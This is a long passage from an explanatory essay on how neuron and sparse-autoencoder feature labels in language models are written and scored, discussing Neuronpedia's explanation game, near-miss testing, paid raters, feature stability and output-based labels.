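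Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons like these to compare formulas. They scored every neuron with every candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones. A perfect formula would get 1, and guessing would get about 0. Correlation got the highest result, 0.88, followed by cosine similarity with 0.87, AUPRC with 0.84, and F1 and IoU, both with 0.81. Recall got only 0.67, and correlation with top-and-random sampling got 0.66. Precision got 0.80 even though it fails the missing-labels test, perhaps because most of the wrong labels were unrelated to the neuron and few were too narrow.

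Cosine similarity is sensitive to a constant added to a neuron's activations, a weakness that the spoiled labels didn't reveal. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to all the activations of a set of neurons, cosine similarity's result fell from about 0.90 to 0.04. (The paper's text gives a larger fall, from 0.99 to 0.01.) The other formulas were unaffected. Adding a constant need not change what the network does, since the next layer can subtract it, so Oikarinen and colleagues recommend correlation instead. They also caution that neurons in the last layer may differ from those in the middle, which most need explaining.

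Another approach is to test explanations on functions built with known rules. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) created more than 2,000 such small functions and asked language models to work out the rules by trying inputs. One function returns the capital of a country, unless the country is in South America, in which case it returns "undefined". Others imitate neurons, including polysemantic ones. One of these gives a high value to words related to either winter sports or plants.

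When a model wrote code for a numerical function, the researchers could easily check it by running the code and comparing its outputs with the real ones. When a model described a function in words, they gave a second model the description and three pairs of inputs and outputs, and asked which pair came from the function. The other two pairs came from different functions, so a rough description could be enough. For example, the second model could correctly choose "Germany, Berlin" from the description "Gives a country's capital", even though that description leaves out the South American exception. The researchers therefore also tested whether models could identify the exceptions.

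The best system was an agent that chose its own inputs, formed a hypothesis and revised it after each result. It did better than methods that only read preselected examples, but it still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its descriptions tended to capture a function's general behaviour but miss local details. Today's models would probably do better than those of 2023. Even a perfect result on *FIND* would not show that a method works on real neurons, because each function in the benchmark has a rule that somebody could write down in advance.

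## How explanations proposed by users could be scored

Players of Neuronpedia's game explained real neurons, for which nobody had the right answers, whereas the small functions in *FIND* have known rules. The players wanted a score within seconds, so Johnny Lin reused OpenAI's simulation scoring.

### How the game worked

At launch, the game gave players one neuron at a time as a "puzzle", with the texts that activated the neuron most strongly as "clues". Players could vote for an existing explanation, write a new one, or skip the neuron. All the puzzles came from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. An advanced mode also let players type in their own text and see how strongly it activated the neuron.

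Each new explanation went to a scorer that Lin had adapted from OpenAI's code. According to the documentation for Neuronpedia's scorer, it tested each explanation on the 20 texts that activated the neuron most strongly, each 64 tokens long. The documentation lists the price of one score as about $0.30, slightly more than the $0.24 Lin gave when the game opened.

Lin's scorer used only texts that strongly activated the neuron, whereas OpenAI's version also used random texts. Lin's scorer could therefore penalise a label for being too broad only if those texts also contained words that fitted the label but didn't activate the neuron.

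By its public release, the game had become an RPG with pixel art, potions and a shop. Players wrote explanations in Explain Mode and checked other people's in Dig Mode, which earned them "Bones" to spend on hats. During the trial period, they wrote about 3,000 explanations, verified over 2,000 and cast over 500 votes. Lin later put the final total at more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

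### Why beating GPT-4 proved little

Players' labels outscored GPT-4's about half the time, as would be expected if the labels were equally good and chance decided which scored higher. A player who tried again after a low score would win more often. With three equally good attempts against GPT-4's one, the player's best label would win three times out of four.

Players also had some choice over which neurons to explain. They could vote for GPT-4's label if they liked it, so they had more reason to write a new one when they thought the label was poor. The new explanations may therefore have been mostly for neurons that GPT-4 had explained badly, where players had an advantage even if they were no better than GPT-4 in general.

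The scorer also tested labels on the same kind of text that players had read as clues. A player could do well by naming the word with the highest activation in each clue, without finding out whether the neuron fired on that word elsewhere. Lin's documentation lists three real neurons for which he thought the scorer preferred the wrong label:

- The top-scoring label for one neuron was "the words 'chapter' and 'on'". Lin preferred a label about the structure of written media, especially chapters and themes.
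- Another neuron fired on "she" only as part of "shelled", but GPT-4's label "female pronouns and related phrases" had the top score.
- A third neuron fired on phrases about spending a portion of time, but "the word 'time'" scored highest.

People may well have written better labels than GPT-4 did in 2023, since people did better in OpenAI's own comparison. But the game's scores add little evidence for this, because some of the winning labels were worse than the ones they beat.

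### Problems with voting

Votes could in principle have corrected the scorer's mistakes, but players saw the existing explanations before thinking of their own, and two worried that this would bias their answers. One avoided looking at the existing explanation until he had formed an opinion, and asked Lin to hide it behind a button.

Lin replied that he displayed the existing answers to discourage duplicates. The game rejected only exact copies, so players could submit both "banana" and "bananas" for the same neuron. If three people voted for "banana", three for "bananas" and four for "cherry", "cherry" would win even though six of the ten voters chose "banana" or "bananas".

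Lin considered having GPT-4 detect near-duplicates and count each one as a vote for the existing explanation. This would let the game hide other people's answers until a player had submitted their own. But he saw that a loose check could throw away good explanations, because two labels that look almost the same, such as "cat" and "cat after a colour word", can score very differently.

Some neurons have several meanings, and one player wanted a symbol to separate them, as in "the letter c in the middle of a word | names of towns near Berlin". Lin answered that players could write "or". If a neuron fires equally often on two unrelated things, a label for only one of them has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. Joining the two labels with "or" raises F1 to 1.

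But labels that join several meanings make the duplicate problem worse. Players can list four meanings in 24 orders, and each order would count as a separate explanation. If players submit the meanings separately, a voter who can choose only one has to reject others that are partly right. Lin thought the site would eventually need ranked voting or a way to choose several explanations.

Players also couldn't vote against every label. Nanda's "polysemantic mess" button would have helped, and another player wanted an option to say they weren't sure any explanation fitted. Lin agreed that skipping didn't record this information. A skip could mean that the neuron had too many meanings, that it seemed to do nothing, or that the player was bored.

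Players earned a point even for skipping, which one player said made the points feel meaningless. Lin rewarded skipping because players who earned points only for voting would be tempted to vote for bad explanations. His rule removed that temptation but gave players no reason to think hard before voting. A game could address both problems by including some neurons whose correct explanations are known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, and giving extra points for getting them right.

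Some of the earliest votes were accidental. Several players didn't realise that clicking on an explanation would cast a vote and move them to the next neuron, so Lin added a warning. But even careful voters mostly judged how well a label fitted the texts that activated the neuron most strongly, so they could easily favour a label that was too broad, as the scorer did.

### What the site does with user explanations now

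Lin closed the game because it served only one part of one research question, but users could still contribute. After he added SAE features, anyone could submit an explanation of a feature and get a machine score for it. Lin's own explanation of a feature related to Star Wars scored 96 out of 100.

Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) still invites users to add explanations and vote on them. The site may publicly credit contributors by username, and researchers can export the explanations for analysis. The terms forbid spam and attempts to abuse the voting system.

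User explanations are now a tiny part of Neuronpedia's collection. The roughly 10,000 from the game would make up about 0.02% of the explanations the site held in March 2025. Recent explanations written with OpenAI's method, which the site calls *oai_token-act-pair*, come from models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

### When "cat" beats the right answer

Lin thought one of the game's most significant flaws was that the scorer didn't account for context. His example was a neuron that activates most strongly on texts containing "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat". The explanation "cat with a color before it" should score highest, but he said "the word 'cat'" often did.

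Suppose a collection has 10,000 texts, of which 400 contain the word "cat". In 100 of those, a colour word comes just before "cat", and the neuron fires on these 100 texts and no others. The other 300 contain what might be called plain cats. The label "cat" fits every text on which the neuron fires, so its recall is 1. But the neuron fires on only 100 of the 400 texts that fit, so precision is 0.25 and F1 is 0.4. Counting each text as 1 or 0, the correlation over the whole collection is

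(0.01 − 0.01 × 0.04) / √(0.01 × 0.99 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 0.49

where 0.01 is the share of texts on which the neuron fires and 0.04 is the share that fit the label. "Cat after a colour word" gets 1 on all four measures, so a test on the whole collection would easily pick it out.

The neuron's 20 strongest texts all mention coloured cats. If none of them also mentions a cat without a colour, the labels "cat" and "cat after a colour word" fit equally well and should tie. The wrong label, "cat", can still win if the simulator applies the right one less accurately. For example, given "cat after a colour word", the simulator might predict full activation on "cat" and half activation on the colour word. The right label would then score 0.89, and "cat" would score 1.

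Random texts don't help much. The chance that OpenAI's five random texts include at least one plain cat is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. Lin suggested trying ten strong texts and ten random ones, which raises the chance to 26%, but a single plain cat would lower the score for "cat" only to 0.95, still higher than the right label's score.

The table compares several sets of 20 texts of 64 tokens each. It assumes that no text contains more than one cat and that the simulator makes the same mistake about colour words throughout.

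| Texts used for scoring | "Cat" | "Cat after a colour word" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 strongest | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 10 strong, 10 random, no plain cats | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 10 strong, 10 random, one plain cat | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 10 strong, 10 with plain cats | 0.70 | 0.89 |

The right label scores best only in the last row, where the scorer uses near-miss texts, which resemble the strong ones but don't activate the neuron. With ten random texts, the right label would score best only if at least three of them mentioned plain cats, which would happen about once in 350 tries.

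One of Neuronpedia's current scoring methods, *eleuther_fuzz*, would probably miss the mistake too. It is a form of fuzzing that uses 100 texts that activate a feature and 100 that don't. About three of the inactive texts would contain a plain cat, but the method marks tokens in those texts at random. If it marks one of the 64 tokens in each, there is only about a 5% chance that it marks any plain cat, so "cat" would usually get a perfect score.

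### Finding and weighting near-misses

For a label like "cat", a scorer can find near-misses by searching for other texts that contain the word. For "female pronouns", it would find ordinary sentences containing "she", and the neuron that fires on "shelled" would not fire on them. For more abstract labels, a person or a language model has to write the near-misses.

Players could have done some of this work in the advanced mode. Someone who suspected that the label "cat" was too broad could type "the cat sat on the mat" and check the neuron's activation. The game could have rewarded players for finding texts that disproved another player's label, which would have given them a task with a clear right answer.

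Another method is to remove words from a text that strongly activates the neuron. A commenter on the launch announcement was already doing this, deleting one token at a time to see which deletions changed the activation most. If the activation disappears when "black" is deleted from "a black cat", the label needs to mention the context. This test doesn't show which other words would work in place of "black", so it is better at detecting a missing condition than describing it.

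A test with many near-misses overrepresents them, but weighting the texts can correct this. Suppose a scorer draws 40 of the 400 cat texts and 40 of the 9,600 others. Cat texts make up half the sample but only 4% of the collection, so each should count as 0.04/0.5 = 0.08 of a text, and each of the others as 0.96/0.5 = 1.92 texts. The neuron will fire on about ten of the 40 cat texts and not on the other 30. With these weights, the correlation for "cat" across just 80 texts is about 0.49, the same as for the whole collection.

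The scorer still has to look for texts that don't fit the label a player proposes. If a player wrote "black cat" for a neuron that also fires on white and blue cats, a search for texts about black cats would find no mistakes, because the neuron fires on all of them. The scorer could find the mistake by sampling texts on which the neuron fires, from across its whole range of activation, since these would include white and blue cats.

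### Other ways to improve the score

Lin thought Neuronpedia had enough explanations and activations to train his planned scoring model. A trained scorer could be cheaper than GPT-4 and better at applying labels that mention context. But if it learned from the existing scores, it would learn to favor "cat". It would need examples whose labels someone had already checked against near-misses.

Lin also suggested running a second prompt that adjusts each score to give more weight to context. This would help with the cat neuron but cause mistakes elsewhere. If a neuron fires on every cat, the label "cat after a colour word" is too narrow, but the adjustment would still raise its score for mentioning context. The only way to tell which label is right is to check whether the neuron fires on cats when no colour word comes first.

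One player suggested pattern matching, which works better for labels about words and spelling. A player could write a pattern for any word from a list of colours followed by "cat", and a computer could check it against all 10,000 texts in moments. The score would take into account every text that mentions a cat without a colour, and no language model would have to interpret the label. If the player left out "ginger" and ten of the 100 texts about coloured cats used that word, recall would be 0.9 and F1 would be 0.95. The player could see which texts the pattern had missed and correct the pattern. But a player with no technical knowledge might struggle to write one.

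Another player proposed saving money by letting people vote first and having a machine score only the popular explanations. At $0.24 each, scoring 3,000 explanations costs $720, while scoring the most popular tenth would cost $72. Lin liked the idea, but most explanations had few votes or none, with only about one vote for every six explanations over the trial period. Voting first could also leave the correct cat label unscored if voters preferred the simpler one.

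Lin built Dig Mode to let players score one another's explanations but never had time to connect it to Explain Mode, so players' checks didn't affect anyone's score. The checks also took time to arrive, whereas the machine could score an explanation immediately. A game could use both, with a provisional machine score at first and a final score after other players had checked the explanation.

With any scoring method, players who can see the test texts can write labels to fit them. Neuronpedia let users click on a score to see how it was calculated. This helps honest players improve their labels, but it also helps others list the words that earn points. A fairer design would use one set of texts for feedback and a hidden set for the leaderboard. The hidden set would have to include near-misses and weaker activations, because "cat" would win again if the set were just 20 more of the texts that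 activate the neuron most strongly. The set would also need to be replaced occasionally, because a player who submits enough labels can work out which labels score well.

I think adding near-misses should come first among these remedies, because without them a better scorer or more votes can still favour the wrong label. If a label can be written as a pattern, pattern matching should determine which texts fit it. For other labels, somebody has to decide, and people make mistakes at this too.

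### Paying people to judge labels

Researchers who explain image networks often pay people online to judge explanations. Many of these studies use only the images that activate a neuron most strongly, so, like Lin's scorer, they don't check whether an explanation fits weaker activations. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested ways to cover the full range of activations at a reasonable cost.

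The researchers gave each rater an explanation and 15 images, and asked them to select the images that contained the concept, instead of judging whether the explanation was good. They then calculated the correlation between these selections and the neuron's activations. Dig Mode could work the same way, with players marking the texts that fit a label before seeing where the neuron fired.

Checking every image this way is expensive. The researchers paid $0.06 for each set of 15 images, including fees, or $0.004 per judgement. With three raters for each of 50,000 images, evaluating one explanation costs $600.

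Random sampling reduces the number of texts to check, but it works badly for rare concepts. In a random sample of 180 texts from the cat collection, only about two would activate the neuron, and there is a 16% chance that none would. The researchers therefore used importance sampling, which draws informative inputs more often and weights them to correct for the uneven sampling, as with the 80 texts above.

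The most informative inputs are those that contribute most to the correlation. For each image, the researchers used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate whether the image fits the label. They multiplied this estimate by the neuron's activation, after subtracting the average from each. The larger the product, ignoring its sign, the more likely they were to draw the image. They drew 20% of the sample purely at random, so that SigLIP's mistakes could not exclude an image completely.

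Oikarinen and colleagues report that this reduced the number of inputs needed by a factor of about 13. The reduction depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. When it recognised a concept almost perfectly, a sample of 180 images gave an average error of 9%, compared with 68% for random sampling. When it did little better than guessing, both errors were about 27%. A guide model would probably help less with a label such as "the speaker is lying", which is harder to recognise.

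This method also isn't designed specifically to catch labels that are too broad. For the cat neuron, even with a perfect guide model, a sample of 180 would include about 135 coloured cats but only about five plain ones, which is no more than random sampling would draw. A scorer for user explanations should probably include more plain cats, because they distinguish the two labels.

### Combining unreliable votes

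The researchers used raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. These errors matter most when a concept is rare. If one rater with that error rate checked all 10,000 texts for cats, they would correctly mark 308 of the 400 cat texts but also wrongly mark 2,208 others. Only 12% of the marked texts would be cat texts.

Taking the majority vote of three people lowers the error rate to about 13%, but only 21% of the marked texts would contain a cat. The majority rule treats two yes votes out of three as a definite yes, even though two people wrongly marking an ordinary text is more likely than a rare concept being present.

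*Beyond Top Activations* instead uses Bayes' rule, which combines the votes with a starting estimate, or prior, of how likely the concept is to be present. With a prior of 5%, three yes votes give a probability of

(0.77³ × 0.05) / (0.77³ × 0.05 + 0.23³ × 0.95) ≈ 0.66

The other results come from the same formula:

| Yes votes out of three | Majority vote | Probability that the concept is present |
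|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0.1% |
| 1 | No | 1.5% |
| 2 | Yes | 15% |
| 3 | Yes | 66% |

The researchers use these probabilities in the correlation without rounding them to yes or no, so an uncertain vote has only a small effect. They can also replace the 5% with SigLIP's estimate for each image. They found that pooling votes this way cut the number of ratings needed per input to about a third. Together with importance sampling, it reduced the total cost about 40-fold, to $2.16 per explanation (180 images with three raters each).

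Pooling raters' judgements doesn't remove all the noise. Suppose three people judge every text for "cat after a colour word", each with an independent 23% chance of being wrong. If the label's true correlation is 1, its measured correlation would be only 0.21 with majority voting, or 0.35 with Bayesian pooling and a 5% prior. Real raters probably make fewer mistakes on inputs that obviously don't fit. In their own test, the researchers expected an error of about 20% for $2.16 when SigLIP supplied the priors, and about 25% with a fixed prior.

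Better raters would also help. Fleiss's kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. In a test on ten neurons, the paid raters scored 0.40, while three of the researchers scored 0.77 on a smaller sample. Some of Neuronpedia's players cared a lot about AI safety and might have been more careful than paid raters, but nobody measured this.

### What the paid raters found

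The researchers spent $2,160 comparing five explanation methods on 100 neurons from each of two image networks. The best method was Linear Explanations, which two of them had developed earlier. Its average score was 0.18 on one network and 0.25 on the other. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that it did well because it was the only method designed to explain the whole range of a neuron's activations. The two methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focused on strong activations and wrote labels that were too specific.

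SigLIP may have contributed to Linear Explanations' lead, because it helped produce those explanations and also supplied the priors for pooling the votes. When the researchers used the same 5% prior for every image, Linear Explanations still scored highest on both networks, but its lead over one older method, CLIP-Dissect, was no longer statistically significant. User explanations could face the same problem if models from the same family helped write some of them and judge all of them.

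The method would cost more for language models, because reading takes longer than looking at pictures. Raters took about 15 seconds to judge 15 images, whereas a single 64-token text, about 48 words, takes roughly 12 seconds to read. At the same hourly pay, 180 texts with three raters each would cost about $26 per explanation. Volunteers would do it for free, but they would need 1.8 hours in total per explanation, or 18,000 hours for the 10,000 explanations from Neuronpedia's game.

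SigLIP's automatic judgements alone were about as accurate as 800 human ratings per explanation, or as 100 human ratings combined with SigLIP's estimates. The researchers recommend relying on automatic evaluation when the budget covers fewer than 100 human ratings per explanation. During Neuronpedia's trial, players' votes and checks averaged less than one per explanation, so players would probably have helped more by writing near-miss texts for a machine to use and checking a sample of the machine's judgements.

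## Should single neurons be explained, or something else?

A better scoring method can't help if no short label fits the neuron. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is the most natural unit of computation in a network but not a natural unit for human understanding. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) adds that single-neuron methods typically give clear explanations only for neurons that respond very selectively to one concept. But anyone who gives up on neurons has to choose other units, and a layer has infinitely many directions to choose from.

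### Searching for directions that are easy to explain

As part of the 2023 project by Bills and colleagues, Leo Gao tried choosing directions by how well GPT-4 could explain them. Atkinson and Feucht describe a search that repeats a few steps:

1. Start with a random direction, which means a random weight for every neuron in the layer.
2. Have the explainer write a label for the direction, and have the simulator predict activations from the label.
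3. Keep those predictions fixed and adjust the weights to raise their correlation with the direction's activations.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new direction.

Step 3 works because the predictions are a list of numbers, so we can use calculus to find which small change to the weights would raise the correlation fastest. Suppose a direction fires strongly on years and weakly on fruit, and the explainer labels it "years". The adjustment will reduce the weights of neurons that fire on fruit, so "years" will fit better in the next round.

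In layer 10, the directions found this way had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. About 98.5% of neurons score below 0.718.

This comparison favours the directions because the search changes each direction to fit its label, whereas a neuron is fixed and only its label can change. The 0.147 is also an average over neurons that nobody had selected for their scores. It would be fairer to compare the directions with the best of many neurons, since about 1.5% of neurons score at least as well without any search.

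The search could also fit its test texts too closely. Ten 64-token texts contain 640 tokens, while a direction in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 adjustable weights. With that many weights, some direction will almost always match any list of 640 predictions exactly. A search that kept using the same ten texts could therefore get a near-perfect score for a meaningless direction. Testing on new texts would expose this, but it wouldn't show that the model uses the direction for anything.

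In the experiment, the same kind of explainer and simulator did well on other units in the same layer, so weak tools can't be the only reason neurons scored so badly. Some directions still seemed to have several meanings, though. One Neuronpedia visitor said that a direction from OpenAI's set "seems pretty polysemantic".

### Do SAE features get better explanations?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also find directions, but they don't use labels to do so. A label that fits an SAE feature well is therefore more impressive than one that fits a direction someone adjusted to match the label.

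*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes SAE features as easier to interpret than neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) labelled the features of SAEs with about 32,000 features each. The average detection score was 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5. This is some evidence that the labels are informative, but it doesn't show that features do better than neurons.

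*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested labels for neurons and SAE features in the same way. From each label, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The label passed if the first five had a higher average activation. Labels based on the texts that activated a unit most strongly passed for 85.6% of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but for only 30.3% of SAE features in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. For two sets of features in Google's Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 56.6% and 50.4%.

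The test is easier for neurons than for SAE features, so the neurons' apparent advantage doesn't settle which units have better labels. Llama's neurons almost never have an activation of exactly zero, so one set of sentences will nearly always have a higher average than the other, and even a useless label should pass about half the time. An SAE feature is inactive on most texts, and if none of the ten sentences activates it, both averages are zero and the label fails. A fair comparison would need a score that treats rare and common activations alike, such as correlation over a representative sample of texts.

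### Features that change with the training run

If SAEs found the concepts that a model really uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature with its closest counterpart and counted it as shared if the weights that detect the feature and the direction that represents it each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the counterpart. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features in Pythia-160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 features.

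Even across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features still had convincing labels. One, labelled as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.865, but its closest counterpart in another SAE was almost unrelated. A good label can therefore describe a feature that would disappear if the SAE were retrained. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

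In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75%. Agreement was higher partly because they counted matches more loosely, comparing only the directions that represent the features and letting several features match the same counterpart. Their SAEs were also smaller, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller SAEs agree more.

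Many features were stable, reappearing in nearly every run, while a smaller, unstable group reappeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features, then sets of unstable features four times as large to allow for their lower activity. Removing the unstable features still harmed the model's next-token predictions much less. But the harm was averaged over ordinary text, so removing a feature that matters only in a rare, dangerous situation could have little effect on that average.

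The labels partly indicated which features were unstable. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% of labels for stable ones, and GPT-5, given only the labels, could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy. A developer who can't do many training runs could use the labels as a rough check on which features to trust.

As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differed, so they aren't just noise either. In these regions it may make little sense to ask which direction is the real one, and one label for the whole region could be more useful than a label for each feature.

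### What the features leave out

SAE features also don't add up exactly to the activations they are supposed to explain. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes the relationship as

layer's activations = sum of the active features + error

The error is whatever remains after subtracting the features, and it has no label. When researchers insert an SAE into a model to study its features, they often add the error back so that the outputs stay the same. The model may therefore depend on activity that no label describes, and someone who read every label and found nothing about deception wouldn't have checked that activity.

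Features can be incomplete in other ways. A larger SAE may split one general feature into several specific ones. A specific feature can also fire in some cases where a general one should. For example, a feature for words starting with "L" may fail to fire on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. The general feature's label would then look right but have an exception that nobody could guess from it.

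### A return to neurons

Neurons leave no error because they are the model's own units. Researchers had moved away from them partly because a behaviour seemed to involve too many neurons to study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the number seemed so large partly because earlier comparisons had often used the layer's output, which mixes the neurons together, instead of the activations of the neurons themselves. Using the activations cut the number of units needed to explain a behaviour by a factor of about 100.

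Their main test was whether Llama 3.1 8B used the right verb form, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They looked for a small circuit that produces this behaviour. To check a circuit, they replaced the activations of all units outside it with their averages and calculated

faithfulness = (circuit's result − baseline) / (full model's result − baseline)

The result is how strongly the model favours the right verb over the wrong one, and the baseline is that result when every unit is set to its average activation. If the full model favours the right verb by 4 points and the circuit by 3.8, and the baseline is 0, faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also checked that the behaviour disappeared when they removed only the circuit.

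About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests. SAE circuits needed about as many features, even though they could also include the unlabelled error. The gain depended on both a better way of estimating each neuron's effect and the choice of activations.

Arora and colleagues then used labels from Transluce's system to study how Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with a large estimated effect and picked out 23 with especially meaningful labels. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Adjusting a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

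This is a much better result than Huang and colleagues had with GPT-2 XL, where no single neuron changed an answer as expected. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they also selected neurons differently. Huang and colleagues started from labels and looked for effects, while Arora and colleagues started from effects and used labels to interpret them. Starting from effects seems much more promising for changing a model's behaviour.

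The result shows that a few neurons can produce a behaviour. It doesn't show that each of them has only one meaning, or that most neurons are easy to label, since the 23 neurons were chosen by hand for their clear labels. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. But any test of SAE features should now include neurons, since they need no extra training and don't change from one SAE to the next.

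### Labels with several meanings

Another option is to keep explaining single neurons but allow more complicated labels. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, describes labels for image networks that join concepts with "and", "or" and "not", such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". These labels overlap more closely with the regions where a neuron fires than single concepts do. However, a longer label can't score worse on the images used to choose it, because the search can always keep the simpler one. Testing whether the extra conditions are real therefore requires new images.

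An "or" label treats all its meanings as equally strong. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) instead gives each concept a weight, as in "3 × dog + 2 × cat". This label predicts an activation of 3 for a picture of a dog, 2 for a cat and 5 for both. The method finds the weights by fitting a weighted sum of a few concepts to the neuron's activations.

An explanation that weights its concepts can describe the earlier pet neuron, which fires more strongly on dogs than on the cat. Neither "dog" nor "pet" fitted it perfectly, but "9 × dog + 3 × cat" has a correlation of 1 with its activations. Weights could also make a neuron more useful for monitoring. If one meaning produces much stronger activations than the others, an alarm can respond only to those strong activations.

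Explanations fit real neurons much less closely. Linear Explanations did best in the comparison with paid raters, but its average correlations were no higher than 0.25, so its labels still missed much of what the neurons respond to.

*NeuronScope*, published in January 2026, gives a language-model neuron several labels. GPT-4o first writes long explanations of the texts that activate the neuron most strongly, then splits them into single conditions, such as "fires when the '#' symbol appears in a code comment". The system groups similar conditions and picks one to represent each group. It then rewrites each chosen condition for up to five rounds, with eight new versions per round, and keeps the version with the highest simulation score.

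The researchers did this for the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Subject model | Meanings per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

These scores show that rewriting helps, but they don't show that several labels are better than one, because both columns are for labels that had already been split. The comparison with Transluce's single labels has only examples, with no scores.

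The number of meanings *NeuronScope* finds is also doubtful, because it groups phrases that GPT-4o wrote rather than the texts that activated the neuron. A wordier explanation could therefore make a neuron seem to have more meanings. For one Llama neuron, Transluce's label was the names of certain US cities, often with a university nearby. *NeuronScope* replaced this with three labels: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world. Rolla is a university town, and the third label includes the other two, so this looks more like one meaning described at three levels of detail.

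### What makes a unit fire and what the unit does

Whichever unit they are for, all these labels describe inputs and leave out what the unit does to the output. OpenAI's full-stop neuron might prompt a capital letter or count sentences, but its label doesn't specify which, if either. The neuron that switched Llama's answers from capitals to states has a label about the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. That label describes when the neuron fires, but not that it helps the model name a capital.

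Explaining a feature sometimes requires knowing both what activates it and which words it makes more likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires on sentences about business and competition and makes words about war more likely. Together, these suggest that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

They compared the usual method, which uses the strongest texts, with two methods based on a unit's effect on the output:

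- **VocabProj** multiplies the unit's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final list of numbers into a score for every token. An explainer then describes the 50 tokens that the unit raises most and the 50 it lowers most.
- **TokenChange** forces the unit to a high activation on 32 random texts and records which tokens' scores change most. The explainer describes those tokens.

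VocabProj needs only one multiplication, but it ignores any effect that passes through later layers. TokenChange includes those effects because it runs the whole model.

The researchers calculated an output score by having the model write text with the unit's activation forced up, then doing the same for two random units. A judge read the label and chose which of the three sets of text matched it, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The input score comes from the test with five activating and five neutral sentences.

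| Label based on | SAE features: input | SAE features: output | Neurons: input | Neurons: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest texts | 56.6% | 49.2% | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| VocabProj | 50.1% | 56.5% | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| TokenChange | 44.7% | 54.9% | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| Data from all three | 66.6% | 64.9% | 86.2% | 41.8% |
| All three labels joined | 57.7% | 66.9% | 84.9% | 44.6% |

The features come from Gemma 2 2B and the neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For neurons, labels based on the strongest texts did little better than guessing on the output test. SAE features from the corresponding part of Gemma's layers also did poorly, scoring only 35.1%, so the weakness isn't specific to neurons. The features in the table come instead from the running total that each layer adds to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a single layer changes this total only gradually, which makes units inside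 the layer harder to use for steering.

TokenChange has a built-in advantage on the output test because both artificially raise the unit's activation and look at the resulting words. The test is also fairly easy, since even a vague label can rule out two random units. But the combined labels for features scored higher than the usual ones on both tests, which is good evidence that inputs and outputs provide different information.

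A stronger explainer doesn't seem to remove the need for both. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same two kinds of score on SAE features at two layers in each of three models. Replacing Neuronpedia's default GPT-4o-mini labels with GPT-5 labels raised the input scores by about 13 percentage points on average, but the output scores by only about 3.

Output-based labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Some SAE features are "dead": they never fire on any text in a collection, so the usual method has no examples to describe. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features from Gemma and built test texts from the tokens and labels that the output-based methods produced. These texts activated 62% of the features in the running total and 9% of those inside layers. An auditor therefore can't assume that a feature with no example texts is inactive in use.

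Both output-based methods describe a unit by its effect on particular words, so they work badly for units that affect something else. If the full-stop neuron makes the next word start with a capital letter, a list of the tokens it promotes should show this. If it instead adds to a count of sentences, the list may look random, and researchers would have to find out which later neurons use the count.

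## Can a model explain its own internals?

All the explainers so far have worked from the outside, by reading texts that activate a unit or lists of words that it promotes. The model that contains the unit already makes use of it, so perhaps it could describe the unit more directly. People who ask whether a model can explain itself may have any of three procedures in mind:

- **Text reading:** the model reads texts that activate one of its own neurons and describes what they have in common.
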